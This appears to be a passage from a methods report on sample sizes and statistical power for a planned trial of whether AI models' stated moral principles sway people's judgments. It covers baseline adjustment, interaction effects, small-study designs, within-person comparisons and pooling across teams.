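How much a starting score reduces the number of participants a trial needs depends on how researchers use it. According to *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*, adjusting for a starting score that has a correlation of r with the outcome multiplies the required number by 1 − r², while subtracting the starting score from the outcome multiplies it by 2(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, adjusting reduces the required number by a quarter, while subtracting leaves it unchanged. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* reports that most such correlations for patients' questionnaires lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Ana's trial can therefore report rises in scores, which are easy to understand, but should test them by adjusting for starting scores.

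Five groups of 393 add up to 1,965 people. Lyu and colleagues lost 21% of their participants over three sessions, so at that rate the trial would have to start with about 2,500 people to finish with 1,965. If the sessions take 75 minutes altogether and pay $20 an hour, paying participants would cost up to $62,500.

The largest numbers in the table are for the incidental question of whether a model's lean influences people more when they read their own principle than when they read a stranger's. To answer it, researchers need a two-by-two design that crosses own and mismatched principles with models A and B. They calculate the gap between the models among people who read their own principle, then subtract the gap among people who read a stranger's.

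*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why this takes so many people. With the same total number of people, a simple comparison uses two averages, each based on half of them. A difference of differences uses four averages, each based on a quarter, and the errors in all four add up. Its standard error is twice as large, so it takes four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size. The effect is often smaller, and if it is half the size, the trial needs 16 times as many people.

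The five-group trial has only about 196 people reading mismatched principles from each model, so it would detect a difference of differences of 0.2 standard deviations about 37% of the time. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 recent psychology studies and found a median power of 18% to detect a typical-sized effect of this kind. Low power also inflates the estimates that reach significance. In the 2023 explanation, a study with 80% power for the simple comparison has only 10% power for a difference of differences half as large, and significant estimates of that difference average more than three times its true value.

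*Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* warns that one trial generally can't both test two treatments efficiently and find out how they interact. Ana's trial should list the difference of differences as exploratory and report its interval without concluding whether the treatments interact.

### What a small study should keep

Most studies in this area have far fewer than 1,965 participants. Lyu and colleagues analysed data from 124 people in their first experiment, Rahman and colleagues from 200, and Blair and colleagues from nine in their car study. A trial that split 200 people into five groups of 40 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.63 standard deviations or larger. That is more than 12 points of consistency, whereas the best groups in the invented results gained 9.

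Two groups of 100 would be more useful. The best pair is probably one group that gets their own principle from model A and another that gets their own principle from model B. Position is a more precise measure than consistency because it correlates so highly with where people started. With 100 people per group, the gap in position between the models has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a gap of 12 would be obvious. The 4-point advantage in consistency over a mismatched principle has a margin of 5.5 points, and the study would detect it only 29% of the time. Comparing two models also requires no deception.

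This study couldn't show that the tool helps anyone. It would also be better at finding influence than at ruling it out. Even if the true gap were zero, the study would have only about an even chance of showing that the gap is under 3 points. But if it found a gap of 12 points, the designers would know they had something to fix before anyone paid for the larger trial.

The choice of a third group depends on what the trial is meant to find out. The unaided group is needed to decide whether to offer the tool, and the mismatched-principle group to test whether the tool draws on people's own views. The retest-only group can be dropped first, because earlier studies of repeated moral judgments already give a rough idea of the noise and the unaided group judges the same cases twice anyway. Without a retest-only group, though, researchers can't say how much thinking alone achieved.

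Asking each person more questions can reduce the number of people needed. With ten pairs, much of the spread in consistency scores comes from random slips. If the average score is about 75%, doubling the pairs to 20 would lower the number needed per group from 393 to about 310.

A trial also needs fewer people if each person serves as their own control. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, testing about 197 people both ways can give as precise an estimate as testing 786 people one way each. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, all 53 participants discussed some events with a persuasive chatbot and others with a neutral one. But some comparisons may not include everyone. In that study, the comparison that needed events a person had rated low included only 26 people.

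Ana can't read model A's principle for half of her hospital cases and model B's for the rest, because either principle would affect how she judges all of them. She could instead read one model's principle about hospital patients and the other's about self-driving cars, with the models assigned to topics at random. The principle for one topic might still affect her judgments about the other, since a principle like saving the most years of life applies to both.

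Lakens notes that excluding very small effects usually takes a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. If four teams each tested 100 people per model, using the same cases, the same two versions of the tool and the same outcome measures, they would have 400 people per model in total. Their combined estimate could reliably exclude a 3-point gap, which no single team could do alone.
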